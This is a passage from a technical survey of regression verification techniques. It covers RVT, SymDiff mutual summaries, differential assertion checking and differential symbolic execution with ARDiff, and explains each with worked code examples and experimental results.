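The first round shows that the old version can return only 1, 2 or 5. None of these is negative, so the second round eliminates 2. Veitsman adds this restriction to the symbol, and the proof succeeds because the solver can no longer reach the lines that differ. If RVT has already proved two functions equivalent, it can restrict their symbol further to the values in both estimates, since any value they return must be possible for both.

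The technique does not help with the previous example. The estimate again begins with every integer, and adding n to an arbitrary integer can still give any integer. The calculation therefore stops with the estimate unchanged, without showing that the sum is never negative.

A different problem arises when one version stops recursing earlier than the other, as in Veitsman's two factorial functions:

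```
old:  if (n <= 1) return 1;  return n * fact(n - 1);
new:  if (n <= 0) return 1;  return n * fact(n - 1);
```

For n = 1, the old version returns 1 and the new one returns 1 × U(0), where U is the shared symbol. The real function returns 1 for 0, but nothing requires U(0) to equal 1. Veitsman solves this by splitting the inputs. If n is 1 or less, at least one version returns without recursing, so RVT keeps the real functions and unrolls the other version until it stops too. If n is 2 or more, both versions recurse on n − 1, and the shared symbol works as usual.

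This kind of failure is sometimes useful. The earlier edit to `sum`, from `n <= 0` to `n == 0`, introduced a bug but preserved partial equivalence, and the basic rule still rejects it. For n = −1, the old version returns 0 and the new one returns −1 + U(−2), so the check fails and gives the programmer a reason to investigate. Splitting the inputs would not hide the bug either, because RVT would keep unrolling the new version until it ran out of time.

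### Functions in and out of sync

Sayedoff and Strichman call two recursive functions in sync if, on every input, either both call themselves with the same set of arguments or neither calls itself. The basic rule usually succeeds on such functions and usually fails on others. Their main example is a pair of functions for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Both return 0 for n below 1 and 1 for n = 1 or 2. For larger n they continue with

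```
old:  return f1(n - 1) + f1(n - 2);
new:  return f2(n - 2) + f2(n - 2) + f2(n - 3);
```

The new version is correct, because the (n − 1)th number is itself the sum of the (n − 2)th and the (n − 3)th. For n = 4, however, the old version calls itself on 3 and 2, while the new one calls itself on 2 (twice) and 1. With the shared symbol U, the solver has to compare

```
old:  U(3) + U(2)
new:  U(2) + U(2) + U(1)
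```

No constraint links U(3) to the other values, so the solver can set U(3) to 7 and the rest to 0. The old version then returns 7 and the new one returns 0. With the real values, the old version computes 2 + 1 and the new one computes 1 + 1 + 1, so both return 3.

To repair the proof, RVT unrolls the call `f1(n - 1)` once, which means replacing it with the function's own body for that argument. If n is at least 4, the body returns `f1(n - 2) + f1(n - 3)`, and the comparison becomes

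```
old:  (U(n - 2) + U(n - 3)) + U(n - 2)
new:   U(n - 2) + U(n - 2)  + U(n - 3)
```

These are the same three terms in a different order, so the versions agree whatever U is.

Unrolling creates a new mismatch for n = 3, where the unrolled call returns 1 directly. The solver then compares 1 + U(1) with U(1) + U(1) + U(0) and again finds a false difference. RVT again splits the inputs, using the shared symbol for n ≥ 4 and following the real recursive calls by symbolic execution for n ≤ 3. Those inputs lead to few calls, so symbolic execution quickly confirms that the versions agree.

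An earlier version of the method, in Strichman and Veitsman's *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions*, handled only functions with a single recursive call, and the user had to say how many times to unroll each version. Sayedoff and Strichman extended it to several calls and automated the search for a suitable unrolling. RVT generates a program in which the solver chooses, at every recursive call, whether to unroll it or to stop and record its arguments. The program ends by asserting that the two versions recorded different sets of arguments. CBMC then looks for a violation of the assertion, and any violation gives an unrolling that puts the functions in sync. Since the right unrolling may depend on the path taken through each function, RVT searches separately for each pair of paths.

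Some equivalent functions have no such unrolling. Suppose one version adds up an array from the front and the other from the back:

```
old:  front(i) = a[i] + front(i + 1)      starts at i = 0
new:  back(j)  = a[j] + back(j - 1)       starts at j = n - 1
```

After a few steps, the old version still has to add the end of the array and the new one the beginning. Further unrolling changes how much is left, but the remaining parts coincide only when both are empty. One can unroll both functions completely if the array has a fixed length, but not if it can have any length. A proof would have to relate the sums of different parts of the array and use the fact that the order of addition does not matter, which "equal inputs give equal outputs" cannot express. The tool REVE by Felsing and colleagues instead searches for a suitable invariant for each pair of programs.

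The automatic search also fails on some functions that a person could easily put in sync. One of Sayedoff and Strichman's Fibonacci functions makes three recursive calls in advance but uses only two of the results. The call whose result is unused has no matching call in the other version, and unrolling it only creates more unused calls. In another pair, each call reverses a flag and passes it on. The flag has no effect on the old version's result, but unrolling one version once leaves the flags opposite, so the arguments no longer match.

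Splitting the inputs can fail too. For two functions that compute entries of Pascal's triangle, one recursive call may stop immediately while another continues for a number of steps equal to the size of the input. The symbolic execution tool KLEE timed out on this case.

### What RVT has proved

Godlin and Strichman had used their rules to prove the equivalence of "several non-trivial programs" by the time they published the rules in 2008. Their tool did not yet support all of C, and they left open how many edits to real programs it would be able to verify. They reported that CBMC could usually complete the individual checks easily.

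The later work on recursion used much smaller examples, mostly functions of about a dozen lines or fewer. Veitsman gave the factorial pair and a pair of `sum` functions to three general verifiers, SeaHorn, HSF and Automizer, and none could prove either pair equivalent. Sayedoff and Strichman report that RVT proved the Fibonacci pair above and a variant in which one version takes different steps for odd and even n. REVE failed on both, as did CPAchecker and Ultimate Automizer, two of the strongest tools in a 2022 verification competition. These results show that the similarity between versions is worth exploiting, since the general verifiers attempted the same problems without using it. They are weak evidence of how often programmers' edits put functions out of sync, because the researchers wrote the examples to demonstrate their rules.

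Veitsman also describes a case that suits REVE better. Suppose both versions compute factorials, but the new one has a line that returns 3,628,800 when n = 10. REVE finds the mismatch at 10, runs both versions on that input, confirms that they agree and excludes 10 from the proof. RVT has to unroll the old version ten times to reach the same conclusion.

### Programs with several threads

In many programs, several threads share variables and take turns in an order that the programmer does not control. The same input can then produce different outputs, so definitions of equivalence that assume deterministic programs no longer work. *Regression Verification for Multi-threaded Programs* (Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman, 2012) instead defines two programs as partially equivalent if, for every input, they have the same set of possible outputs.

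For programs without threads, this definition is stricter than the earlier one. If one version returns 0 on some input and the other hangs, they are not equivalent, because the first has a possible output and the second has none. The new "partial equivalence" is the same as full equivalence for deterministic programs.

Threads also make it harder to check one function at a time, because another thread may change a shared variable between any two steps. Chaki and colleagues handle this with another uninterpreted function. They keep a counter c of the reads and writes a function has made so far, and a log of what it did:

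```
t = x;    becomes    t = UF_x(c);   log(read, x);        c = c + 1;
x = e;    becomes    x = e;         log(write, x, e);    c = c + 1;
```

The value of `UF_x(c)` can be anything, since another thread might have written anything to x. But if both versions read x at the same position in their sequences, they receive the same value. Calls to other functions are replaced by calls to uninterpreted functions as before, and the log records their arguments. If the two logs are equal for every pair of functions, the whole programs are equivalent. Each check compares two ordinary functions, so there is no need to consider the orders in which the threads might run.

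The logs have to include reads as well as writes. In this example, all variables start at 0, and x3 and x4 are the outputs:

```
thread 1, old:    t1 = x2;   x1 = 1;    x3 = t1;
thread 1, new:    x1 = 1;    t1 = x2;   x3 = t1;
thread 2, both:   t2 = x1;   x2 = 2;    x4 = t2;
```

The edit swaps two independent lines, which would be harmless in a single-threaded program. Here it allows a new result, x3 = 2 and x4 = 1. For x4 to be 1, thread 2 must read x1 after thread 1 has set it. In the old version, thread 1 has already read x2 by then, so x3 must be 0. In the new version, thread 2 can set x2 to 2 before thread 1 reads it, and a log of writes alone would not show this difference.

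The first rule allows other threads to write any value, so it can reject versions that are equivalent in their actual program. Chaki and colleagues' second rule considers only values consistent with an over-approximation of what the other threads do, so it can prove more pairs equivalent, but the checks are harder. Both rules require a fixed number of threads and do not allow two threads to use the same function.

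A later journal version by Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman adds locks and threads that start while the program is running. It also reports a small experiment on a program with four threads and no loops or recursion. The SMT solver Z3 proved two versions of the program equivalent in less than two seconds. The experiment used a separate method that compares whole programs up to a bound, so it did not test the rules for comparing one function at a time.

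## SymDiff: contracts over pairs of procedures

RVT tries to prove that the two functions in each pair give equal outputs on equal inputs. SymDiff, a tool from Microsoft Research, can prove this too, but it also lets the user state other relations between an old procedure and a new one, where a procedure is a function that may also change global variables. If an edit changes what a procedure returns, the user can still try to prove that something else about it has stayed the same.

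### From source code to a counterexample

Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2012), in *SymDiff*, built the tool to compare programs in Boogie, an intermediate language for verification. Separate translators convert C, C# or x86 code into Boogie, so SymDiff itself does not depend on the original language. Besides assignments, jumps and calls, Boogie has a few commands that guide a verifier:

```
havoc x     give x an arbitrary value
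assume E    ignore every run in which E is false here
assert E    report an error if E can be false here
```

*Differential and cross-version program verification* (Lahiri, 2015), a tutorial on SymDiff, explains how the translation from C handles memory. A pointer becomes an integer, and each field of a data structure gets its own array, indexed by those integers. Setting field `f` of the structure at address `p` therefore assigns to one element of the array for `f`. Loops become recursive procedures, as in RVT.

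SymDiff then pairs the procedures of the two versions and, like RVT, builds a program with one assertion for each pair. Boogie's verifier turns this program into a verification condition, a formula that implies the assertion holds if it is proved, and passes it to the SMT solver Z3. For plain equivalence, SymDiff also works up the call graph, as RVT does, and replaces pairs already proven equivalent with shared uninterpreted functions.

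If Z3 cannot prove the formula, it usually returns values that violate it. Suppose a programmer changes one number:

```
old:  if (x > 0) y = x;  else y = 0;
new:  if (x > 1) y = x;  else y = 0;
```

The versions differ only for x = 1. SymDiff shows the path each version takes through its source file on this input, with the values of the expressions along the way. The old version takes the first branch and sets y to 1, while the new one takes the second and sets y to 0. As with RVT, a counterexample that depends on an uninterpreted function can be false.

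### Mutual summaries

Verifiers for single programs usually rely on contracts. A contract for a procedure has a precondition, which must hold when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it returns. Hawblitzel and colleagues extended this idea to pairs. Let f1 be a procedure in the old version and f2 one in the new. A mutual summary C(f1, f2) is a formula that may mention the parameters and return values of both procedures, and the global variables of both versions before and after the call. The pair satisfies the summary if

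```
for every run of f1 that starts in state s1 and ends in state t1,
and every run of f2 that starts in state s2 and ends in state t2,
C(f1, f2) is true of s1, t1, s2 and t2
```

The definition covers every pair of terminating runs, including runs on different inputs. To restrict a claim to equal inputs, the user has to include that condition in the formula. Most pairs of procedures are unrelated, and their summary is "true".

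Hawblitzel and colleagues give an example in which both versions add numbers to a global variable, g1 in the old version and g2 in the new:

```
old:  void f1(int x) { if (x < 100) { g1 = g1 + x;    f1(x + 1); } }
new:  void f2(int x) { if (x < 100) { g2 = g2 + 2*x;  f2(x + 1); } }
```

The two are not equivalent. If both variables start at 0 and x starts at 0, g1 ends at 4,950 and g2 at 9,900. However, the new total is never the smaller one, as long as x is not negative and g2 does not start below g1:

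```
(x1 = x2  and  x1 ≥ 0  and  start(g1) ≤ start(g2))   implies   g1 ≤ g2
```

Here `start(g1)` is the value of g1 when the procedure begins.

To check a summary, SymDiff runs the body of f1, then the body of f2, and asserts C(f1, f2) at the end. It does not enter the calls inside the bodies. Instead, each call to f1 adds a fact R1 to the formula, which records that some run of f1 leads from these starting values to these final values. Calls to f2 add a similar fact R2. An axiom then lets the solver assume the summary for the inner calls:

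```
R1(start and end of a call to f1)  and  R2(start and end of a call to f2)
    implies  C(f1, f2) for those two calls
```

In the example, if x is 100 or more, neither version changes anything, so g1 ≤ g2 still holds. If x is below 100, then g1 + x ≤ g2 + 2x, because x is not negative. Both versions then call themselves with x + 1, so the inner calls meet all the conditions of the summary, and the axiom gives g1 ≤ g2 at the end. The proof needs the condition that x is not negative. If x starts at −200 and both variables start at 0, g1 ends at −15,150 and g2 at −30,300, so g1 ≤ g2 no longer holds.

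Like Godlin and Strichman's rule, this is induction on call depth, so it covers only runs that terminate. *Towards Modularly Comparing Programs using Automated Theorem Provers* (Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2013) added conditions for relative termination, meaning that one version must stop if the other does.

### What the summaries cover

Equivalence is the mutual summary in which equal parameters and globals at the start imply equal results and globals at the end. For this summary, SymDiff can use a single uninterpreted function instead of the axiom, since the solver can derive the same fact by congruence.

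A shared function does not work well for conditional equivalence. In the earlier expression evaluator example, the new version has an extra parameter, `isU`, that switches on unsigned arithmetic. A shared function with one argument would be unsound, because the new version's result also depends on `isU`. A function with two arguments would need a value for `isU` in calls to the old version, which has no such parameter. A mutual summary avoids the problem because it uses separate facts, R1 and R2, for the two procedures, and its formula includes the condition that `isU` is false.

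Compiler validation is a further special case. A compiler often rewrites a loop to make it faster, and one can check the result by comparing the code before and after. Here is a simplified form of an example by Hawblitzel and colleagues, in which the compiler has replaced a multiplication with a running total:

```
before:  i = 0;
         while (i < n) { a[i] = g*i + 3;  i = i + 1; }

after:   i = 0;  v = 3;
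         while (i < n) { a[i] = v;  i = i + 1;  v = v + g; }
```

The second loop has a variable, v, that does not exist in the first. The summary for the two loops therefore has to relate v to the expression it replaced:

```
(i1 = i2  and  v2 = g*i1 + 3  and the arrays are equal at the start)
    implies  the arrays are equal at the end
```

On each pass, both loops write the same value to the same place. Then i grows by 1 and v by g, and since g(i + 1) + 3 = v + g, the conditions hold again for the next pass. SymDiff checked the original example in a few seconds, along with a version whose loop the compiler had unrolled to do two steps per pass. However, the user or the compiler had to provide the summaries, specify which calls to inline and mark where to cut the loops.

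In the 2015 tutorial, Lahiri lists 12 kinds of optimisation that hand-written mutual summaries can handle and six that they cannot. The six include reversing a loop, which changes the order of its writes to an array. RVT has the same difficulty with functions that sum an array from opposite ends. Lahiri considers this limit reasonable because programmers seldom make such complex changes by hand.

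Mutual summaries are more useful when an edit changes how procedures pass values to each other. Lahiri's example is a factorial function that the programmer has rewritten to carry its result along in a second parameter:

```
old:  f1(n)     { if (n == 0) return 1;  return n * f1(n - 1); }
new:  f2(n, a)  { if (n == 0) return a;  return f2(n - 1, a * n); }
```

The old main program calls `f1(n)` and the new one calls `f2(n, 1)`, so both return the factorial of n. RVT cannot pair f1 with f2 because they take different parameters. Ignoring the extra parameter would not help either, since f1(3) is 6 and f2(3, 5) is 30. The two results are related by a factor of a, which gives the summary

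```
n1 = n2   implies   r2 = r1 * a2
```

where r1 and r2 are the return values. If n is 0, then r1 = 1 and r2 = a2, as required. Otherwise, let r be the result of the inner call f1(n − 1). By assumption, the inner call f2(n − 1, a·n) returns r·a·n. The old version returns n·r, so the new result is a times the old one. With a = 1 the two main programs are equivalent.

### The trouble with equivalence

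In *Differential program verification*, a later talk on SymDiff, Lahiri notes that procedures are rarely equivalent after a programmer adds a feature, fixes a bug or refactors the code. No proof technique can fix this problem. Hardware designers routinely check equivalence after changing a circuit's timing, which should not affect its behaviour, but most software changes do affect behaviour. When SymDiff reports a difference, the user still has to decide whether it is intended, and may need to understand how Boogie models memory to read the counterexample.

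There is little data on how often equivalence holds. *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) compared seven sample device drivers from Windows Vista with their Windows 7 versions. SymDiff could not prove equivalence for 15 of the 31 procedures whose text had changed. Equivalence checking was therefore worth trying on these drivers, but about half of the edited procedures needed another approach.

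Lahiri and colleagues proposed differential assertion checking, which tests for relative correctness instead of equivalence. It searches for an input for which every assertion holds in the old version but at least one fails in the new version. If there is no such input, the new version is correct relative to the old one.

To check this, SymDiff gives each version a variable called `ok`, which starts as true. It replaces every `assert(E)` with `ok = ok && E`, so that a failed assertion sets `ok` to false and the run continues. The property then becomes another mutual summary:

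```
(equal inputs and globals at the start)   implies   (ok1 implies ok2)
```

Swapping the versions can change the result of a relative correctness check, because the new version may fix the old version's failures but not add new ones. The guarantee is also fairly weak, since a new version that returns wrong results is relatively correct if its assertions still pass. If the old version fails an assertion on every input, any new version is relatively correct.

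Equivalence is the extreme case of relative correctness. Lahiri and colleagues add the assertion P(output) to the end of both versions, where nothing is known about P. Since P might be true only of the old version's output, the new version is relatively correct only if it returns the same output.

### Copying a string

Lahiri and colleagues' main example is StringCopy, a procedure that copies characters from address `src` to address `dst` until it reaches a zero or runs out of room. In C, `*src` means the value stored at `src`. With the loop rewritten slightly, the two versions are

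```
old:  i = 0;
      while (*src != 0 && i < size - 1) { *dst = *src;  dst++;  src++;  i++; }
      *dst = 0;

new:  i = 0;
      while (i < size - 1 && *src != 0) { *dst = *src;  dst++;  src++;  i++; }
      *dst = 0;
```

The programmer has only swapped the two conditions, but C evaluates the left one first and skips the right one if the left is false. The old version therefore reads `*src` even when no room remains, and that address may lie outside the buffer.

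To prove that the new version never accesses memory outside its buffers, the user has to represent the length of each buffer, state how the lengths relate to `size`, state that the buffers do not overlap, and find a loop invariant showing that `dst` stays within bounds. If the user omits the assumptions about inputs, the verifier raises alarms about calls that no sensible program makes, such as one in which `src` is not a valid address.

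For the relative check, Lahiri and colleagues put `assert(Valid(p))` before every access to an address p and leave `Valid` undefined. In a single program this would be useless, because the solver could make `Valid` false anywhere and every access would raise an alarm. With two versions, the assertions amount to a comparison of which addresses each one uses. The proof needs only these relational invariants, which connect the variables of the two loops:

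```
src1 = src2      dst1 = dst2      size1 = size2      i1 = i2
memory1 = memory2                 ok1 implies ok2
```

Suppose they hold at the start of a pass. If i < size − 1, both versions read `*src` at the same address and either both continue or both stop. If they continue, they write to the same address and advance the same variables. If i ≥ size − 1, both loops stop, but only the old version may read `*src` first. The new version therefore uses only addresses that the old one also uses, so `ok1 implies ok2` still holds. After the loop, both write a zero to the same `dst`. The proof does not refer to the length of any buffer.

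If we swap the versions, the proof fails, and SymDiff returns an input with `size` equal to 0, an invalid `src` and a valid `dst`. This input exposes the original bug, since only the version that first tests `*src` reads from the invalid address.

The relative check can miss a fault that both versions share. For example, the new version is relatively correct even though both versions write a zero to `dst` when `size` is 0 and the buffer has no room for it.

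SymDiff can find the invariants for StringCopy automatically. It combines each pair of procedures into one procedure, a form of product program, so that tools for single programs can search for invariants that relate the two. SymDiff matches variables by name or type and proposes simple relations between them, such as x1 = x2, x1 ≤ x2 or, for true-or-false variables, x1 implies x2. An algorithm called Houdini then removes any relation it cannot prove on the assumption that the others hold, and repeats this until it can remove no more. The method depends on the programmer having kept most of the variables, which is usually true of an edited program but hardly applies to a retrained neural network, whose units have no names.

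### Patches and warnings

Lahiri and colleagues tested this search on five pairs from Verisec, a collection of extracts from open-source programs with buffer overflows, together with their patched versions. The extracts were about 20 to 50 lines long. They aimed to prove that each patched version used only memory that the buggy version also used. SymDiff proposed between 65 and 187 relations per pair, and Houdini kept between 49 and 117. The remaining relations were enough to prove this in four of the five cases. The fifth, from the Apache web server, also needed a hand-written fact, that a loop index never decreases.

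Equalities alone are not enough for one of the patches, which fixes the mail server Sendmail. The buggy version stores each incoming character at position `fb` and increases `fb` without limit. The patch resets `fb` to 0 when it reaches the end of the buffer. From then on the two values differ, but the patched value is never larger, so Houdini keeps `fb2 ≤ fb1`. Lahiri and colleagues also had to assume that if an address is valid, all lower addresses are valid too. This assumption simplifies the proof, but it could let a patch that writes below the start of the buffer pass the check.

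These proofs rule out new memory errors of the kind checked, but they do not show that the patches work, because an unpatched copy of the buggy program would also be relatively correct.

A second experiment measured how many warnings the relative check removes. It checked for uses of null pointers in 127 versions of seven C programs, into which other researchers had injected bugs. To keep the comparison simple, SymDiff unrolled loops only twice and did not search for invariants. Checking each new version on its own gave warnings for 110 of the 127, while the relative check gave warnings for 50.

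Many of the remaining warnings were probably false. On the six smaller programs, the relative check flagged 35 versions, but a slower check that inlined every called procedure flagged 10. The relative check analyzes each procedure separately, so it includes inputs that the rest of the program never supplies. The inlining check ran out of memory on the seventh program, which had about 9,000 lines. Lahiri and colleagues confirmed that two of the warnings were real bugs caused by the change. The experiment is better evidence about false alarms than about finding bugs, because most of the injected faults did not involve null pointers.

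### Validating the .NET compiler

Equivalence is a more realistic goal for compilers, since most changes to a compiler should not change the meaning of its output. *Will You Still Compile Me Tomorrow?* (Hawblitzel, Lahiri and colleagues, 2013) used SymDiff to check the just-in-time compiler in Microsoft's .NET. The study compiled the same methods with two versions of the compiler and compared the assembly code. The versions came from seven months of development on two branches, with output for x86 and ARM processors. The study compared 29,300 pairs taken at random from 16 test programs.

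When comparing code from one month to the next, SymDiff reported a difference in 2.2% of pairs on average. Earlier tools that compared code before and after optimisation had given false alarms in 10% to 40% of cases. Much of the improvement came from the choice of what to compare, since about 90% of the x86 pairs and just under 70% of the ARM pairs were identical as text and needed no proof. SymDiff reported differences in about 19% of pairs when Hawblitzel and colleagues compared optimised with unoptimised code from the same compiler, and in 29% when they compared x86 with ARM code.

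The validator was not sound. It unrolled loops only twice, and it treated machine numbers as unlimited integers because an exact treatment made Z3 time out on all but small methods. To estimate how many differences it missed, the team put a random fault into one instruction of the newer code in 630 pairs. SymDiff reported 69 of these pairs as equivalent. In 50 of them the fault had no effect, so it missed 19 differences, or 3%. Microsoft's test team later ran the validator on more than 500,000 methods and found 12 bugs that extensive testing had missed. Six made the compiled code incorrect and six made it slower.

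On half a million methods, even a false alarm rate of 1% or 2% produces thousands of reports, and one trace through a long method can take five or ten minutes to understand. Users mainly wanted the tool to group reports with the same cause. Hawblitzel and colleagues first did this by tracing each difference back to the earliest mismatch they could identify. In a comparison of two ways of compiling phone apps, this method sorted 578 of 600 reports into 21 groups. For the month-to-month differences, it could place only 60 of 111.

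Lahiri, Sinha and Hawblitzel, in *Automatic Rootcausing for Program Equivalence Failures in Binaries*, replaced this heuristic with a definition that a verifier can check. A root cause is a pair of assignments, one in each program. If the second program uses the value computed by the first at this point, instead of its own, the two programs become equivalent. It must also be the earliest such pair. In their example, both programs read a value from memory and then call a procedure f:

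```
program 1:  r = M[x];  call f;  s = r;
program 2:  r = M[x];  call f;  s = M[x];
```

Program 1 reuses the value it read earlier from `M[x]`, while program 2 reads `M[x]` again. SymDiff cannot prove them equivalent because f might have changed `M[x]` in between. If program 2 takes the value of s from program 1, the difference disappears, so the two assignments to s are the root cause. An engineer who knows that f does not change `M[x]` can dismiss all reports with this cause at once. The method found a root cause in 34 of 46 cases that compared two ways of compiling the same code, and in 12 of 15 smaller cases that compared x86 code with an optimised version.

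### Carrying assumptions forward

Differential assertion checking has to analyse both versions together, which is hard to add to an existing tool and may be slow on large programs. In *Verification Modulo Versions*, Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues avoid this by analysing the old version first, storing the conditions it needs its environment to meet, and assuming those conditions when they analyse the new version. Most of the conditions concern the results of calls to outside code. Without them, a verifier would assume the worst about those results.

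A condition is necessary if the old version is certain to fail without it, and sufficient if the old version can never fail with it. The two kinds support different conclusions. Take this pair, where `*` is a choice that the verifier cannot predict:

```
old:  y = g();  if (*) assert(y > 0);  else assert(false);
new:  y = g();  if (y is odd) assert(y > 0);  else assert(y > 1);
```

The condition y > 0 is necessary for the old version, because both branches fail without it, but not sufficient, because the second branch always fails. If y > 0 in the new version, both assertions hold, since a positive even number is at least 2. The new version is therefore relatively correct and also fixes a bug.

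Sufficient conditions can expose new bugs instead. Suppose the old version contains only `if (*) assert(y > 0)`, for which y > 0 is sufficient, and the new version subtracts 2 from y before the same test. With y = 1, the new version can fail, so the edit has introduced a regression. Many commercial analysers hide warnings whose text matches an old one, so they could hide this one because the assertion has not changed.

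Logozzo and colleagues built the method for necessary conditions into cccheck, a widely used analyser for C#. They tested it on the three largest projects in ActorFx, an open-source framework, using two versions about three months apart. Without conditions from the old version, cccheck gave 826 warnings on the new one. With them, it proved 600 of the assertions behind those warnings relatively correct, leaving 226 warnings. The researchers removed these in a couple of hours by adding 153 contracts, and found some bugs while doing so.

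On a larger Microsoft code base with 57 projects, the technique proved 568 more assertions in edited methods and cut the warnings there by more than half. It cannot help with new methods, since the old version has no conditions for them. Logozzo and colleagues examined 53 of the remaining warnings by hand and judged 13 appropriate, because the new code relied on assumptions that the old code did not rely on. Most of the others came from limits of the tool. For example, the tool could not store a condition for the elements that a loop visits.

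## Differential symbolic execution: comparing versions path by path

When RVT or SymDiff cannot prove two procedures equivalent, the programmer usually gets a single input on which the procedures seem to differ. If the programmer meant to change the behaviour, it is more useful to know all the inputs that the edit affects, and how. *Differential symbolic execution* (Person, Dwyer and colleagues, 2008) proposed the method of the same name (DSE), which describes each version as a list of paths and compares the two lists. If the lists disagree, DSE reports the sets of inputs involved and what each version does with them.

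Ordinary comparison tools compare the text of source code, so they also flag edits that don't affect how the program runs. Person points out in the 2009 dissertation *Differential symbolic execution* that DSE ignores changes of layout or wording because it compares what the code computes.

### Summaries with shared code left out

Symbolic execution gives each path through a procedure a path condition and an effect. The effect consists of the values that the procedure returns or writes on that path. Together these pairs form the procedure's symbolic summary:

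```
{ (condition 1, effect 1), (condition 2, effect 2), ..., (condition k, effect k) }
```

A deterministic procedure follows only one path for each input, so no input satisfies more than one of the conditions. The conditions divide the inputs into separate groups, called partitions in this literature.

Suppose a programmer changes one comparison in a function that calls another function, g:

```
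old:  if (x > 0)   return g(x);  else return -x;
new:  if (x >= 0)  return g(x);  else return -x;
```

If r is the returned value, the summaries are

```
old:  (x > 0,  r = g(x))    (x ≤ 0,  r = -x)
new:  (x ≥ 0,  r = g(x))    (x < 0,  r = -x)
```

These summaries are short only because they leave out the paths inside g. Any branch in g would add paths, and a loop could add infinitely many. Since g is the same in both versions, DSE replaces it with an uninterpreted function, G.

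Person and Dwyer, in *Generalized Abstract Symbolic Summaries*, extended this step from whole procedures to any unchanged block of code. A block can change several variables, so it needs one uninterpreted function for each variable it may write. The arguments are all the values that the block may read. For example, if both versions contain the loop

```
while (i < n) { s = s + i;  i = i + 1; }
```

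DSE can replace it with

```
(s, i) = (S(i, s, n), I(i, s, n))
```

where S and I are uninterpreted functions of the values before the loop. The list of arguments has to be complete. If S did not depend on n, DSE would conclude that a loop that stops at 10 and one that stops at 20 give the same sum. Person and Dwyer therefore overestimate what a block may read and write.

The paper's example is a loop that walks along a linked list towards its end. The length of the list is unknown, so at each new node symbolic execution has to consider that the next pointer may be null, lead to a node already visited, or lead to a new one. The number of cases therefore keeps growing. If both versions share the loop, a single symbol for the final position replaces all these cases.

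The symbol can also stand for positions that the real loop never reaches, which adds impossible paths to the summaries. This would be a serious problem for a test generator, but it matters less for DSE because the same impossible path often appears in both versions with the same effect. Person and Dwyer had tried their prototype only on small examples of this kind.

### Two kinds of equivalence

Person and colleagues distinguish two ways summaries can match. Two versions are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if they divide the inputs into paths differently. For procedures that always terminate, this is the same as partial equivalence. Partition-effects equivalence is stricter because it requires every path condition in either version to have a logically equivalent one in the other, with the same effect.

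To check functional equivalence, DSE joins the pairs of each summary into one formula and asks a solver for values that make one formula true and the other false:

```
M_old = (x > 0 and r = G(x))  or  (x ≤ 0 and r = -x)
M_new = (x ≥ 0 and r = G(x))  or  (x < 0 and r = -x)

find x, r and G such that  not (M_old ⇔ M_new)
```

We can do the same by hand by combining each old path with each new one:

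| Old path | New path | Inputs on both paths | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | x ≥ 0 | x > 0 | G(x) | G(x) |
| x > 0 | x < 0 | none | | |
| x ≤ 0 | x ≥ 0 | x = 0 | 0 | G(0) |
| x ≤ 0 | x < 0 | x < 0 | −x | −x |

The versions can differ only at x = 0, and they do differ there unless g(0) is 0.

For functional equivalence, DSE reports that at x = 0 the old version returns 0 and the new one returns G(0). For partition-effects equivalence, it removes every pair that has an equivalent partner in the other summary and reports the rest. Here it reports all four pairs, because neither x > 0 nor x ≤ 0 is equivalent to x ≥ 0 or x < 0. These pairs cover every possible input, even though the output can change only at x = 0.

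The stricter comparison is still useful to a team that keeps one test for each path. If the team's only test for the second path is x = 0, that test follows the first path after the edit, leaving the second path untested. A functional comparison would miss this if g(0) were 0.

### Differences that disappear

The solver can interpret G as any function, so it might report a difference at x = 0 with G(0) = 5. This difference is real if g(x) is x + 5. But if g(x) is 2x, then g(0) = 0 and both versions return 0, so they are functionally equivalent and the report is false.

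Refining the abstraction means putting some of the hidden code back. If we replace G(x) with 2x, the solver must satisfy both x = 0 and 2x ≠ −x, which is impossible. A programmer could check this faster by running g on 0, since DSE has already narrowed the question to that single input. Most reported differences cover far too many inputs to test this way.

Restoring all the common code would bring back the loops and branches that DSE was designed to avoid. *ARDiff* (Badihi, Akinotcho and colleagues, 2020) tries to restore only the statements that the proof needs. It begins by hiding all common code, as DSE does, and stops if the solver proves the summaries equivalent. If the solver finds a difference or returns "unknown", ARDiff restores one statement and tries again. It accepts a difference as final only if no choice of values for the remaining symbols could make the summaries match.

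Their main example computes Bessel functions, which are common in physics and signal processing. In simplified form, the two versions are

```
both:        acc = 200;   bess = 2^norm * norm;   twoarg = 2 * arg;

if arg = 0:  old:  res = twoarg * bess;
             new:  res = twoarg;

otherwise:   both: a loop that computes res and bess using powers of 2
             old:  res = res / (200 + bess);
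             new:  res = res / (acc + bess);
```

With all common code hidden, the solver can give `acc` a value other than 200, and the last two lines then differ. ARDiff restores `acc = 200`, which makes them equal. The solver next finds a false difference for `arg = 0`, where `twoarg * bess` need not equal `twoarg`. ARDiff restores `twoarg = 2 * arg`, so `twoarg` is 0 and both versions return 0. The proof succeeds without the loop or any of the powers. If ARDiff had restored the definition of `bess` first, the solver would have returned "unknown" because of the powers in it.

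ARDiff uses three rules to choose the next statement. It prefers a symbol for which some value would make the summaries equal, whatever values the other symbols take. For example, setting u3 to 0 makes both u1·u2·u3 and (u1 + u2)·u3 equal 0. It also prefers symbols that appear more often in one summary than in the other, since these are more likely to cause a difference. Among the statements behind these symbols, it picks the one with the lowest score. The score is the number of loops around the statement plus the number of multiplications, divisions, powers and roots in it.

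Badihi and colleagues tested ARDiff on 73 pairs of equivalent methods and 69 pairs of non-equivalent ones, many of them numerical functions with loops and non-linear arithmetic. They had to write their own version of DSE because the original was not available. DSE gave the right answer for 35 of the equivalent pairs and 27 of the non-equivalent pairs, and ARDiff for 63 and 38. When ARDiff restored statements at random, it solved only 50 and 34, so choosing the right statement accounts for a good part of the improvement. ARDiff took longer than DSE, averaging 50 seconds against 31 on the equivalent pairs and 133 against 81 on the non-equivalent pairs.

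Refinement can also restore too much code. On two non-equivalent pairs, the solver reached the correct answer in an early round, but ARDiff kept restoring code until the formula was too hard to solve.

The results are weaker evidence about everyday edits, because the researchers made most of the changes themselves, using a catalogue of typical faults and refactorings. When no refactoring applied to a method, they added dead code to it. They also left out 14 methods that use strings or arrays, because the symbolic execution engine did not fully support them.

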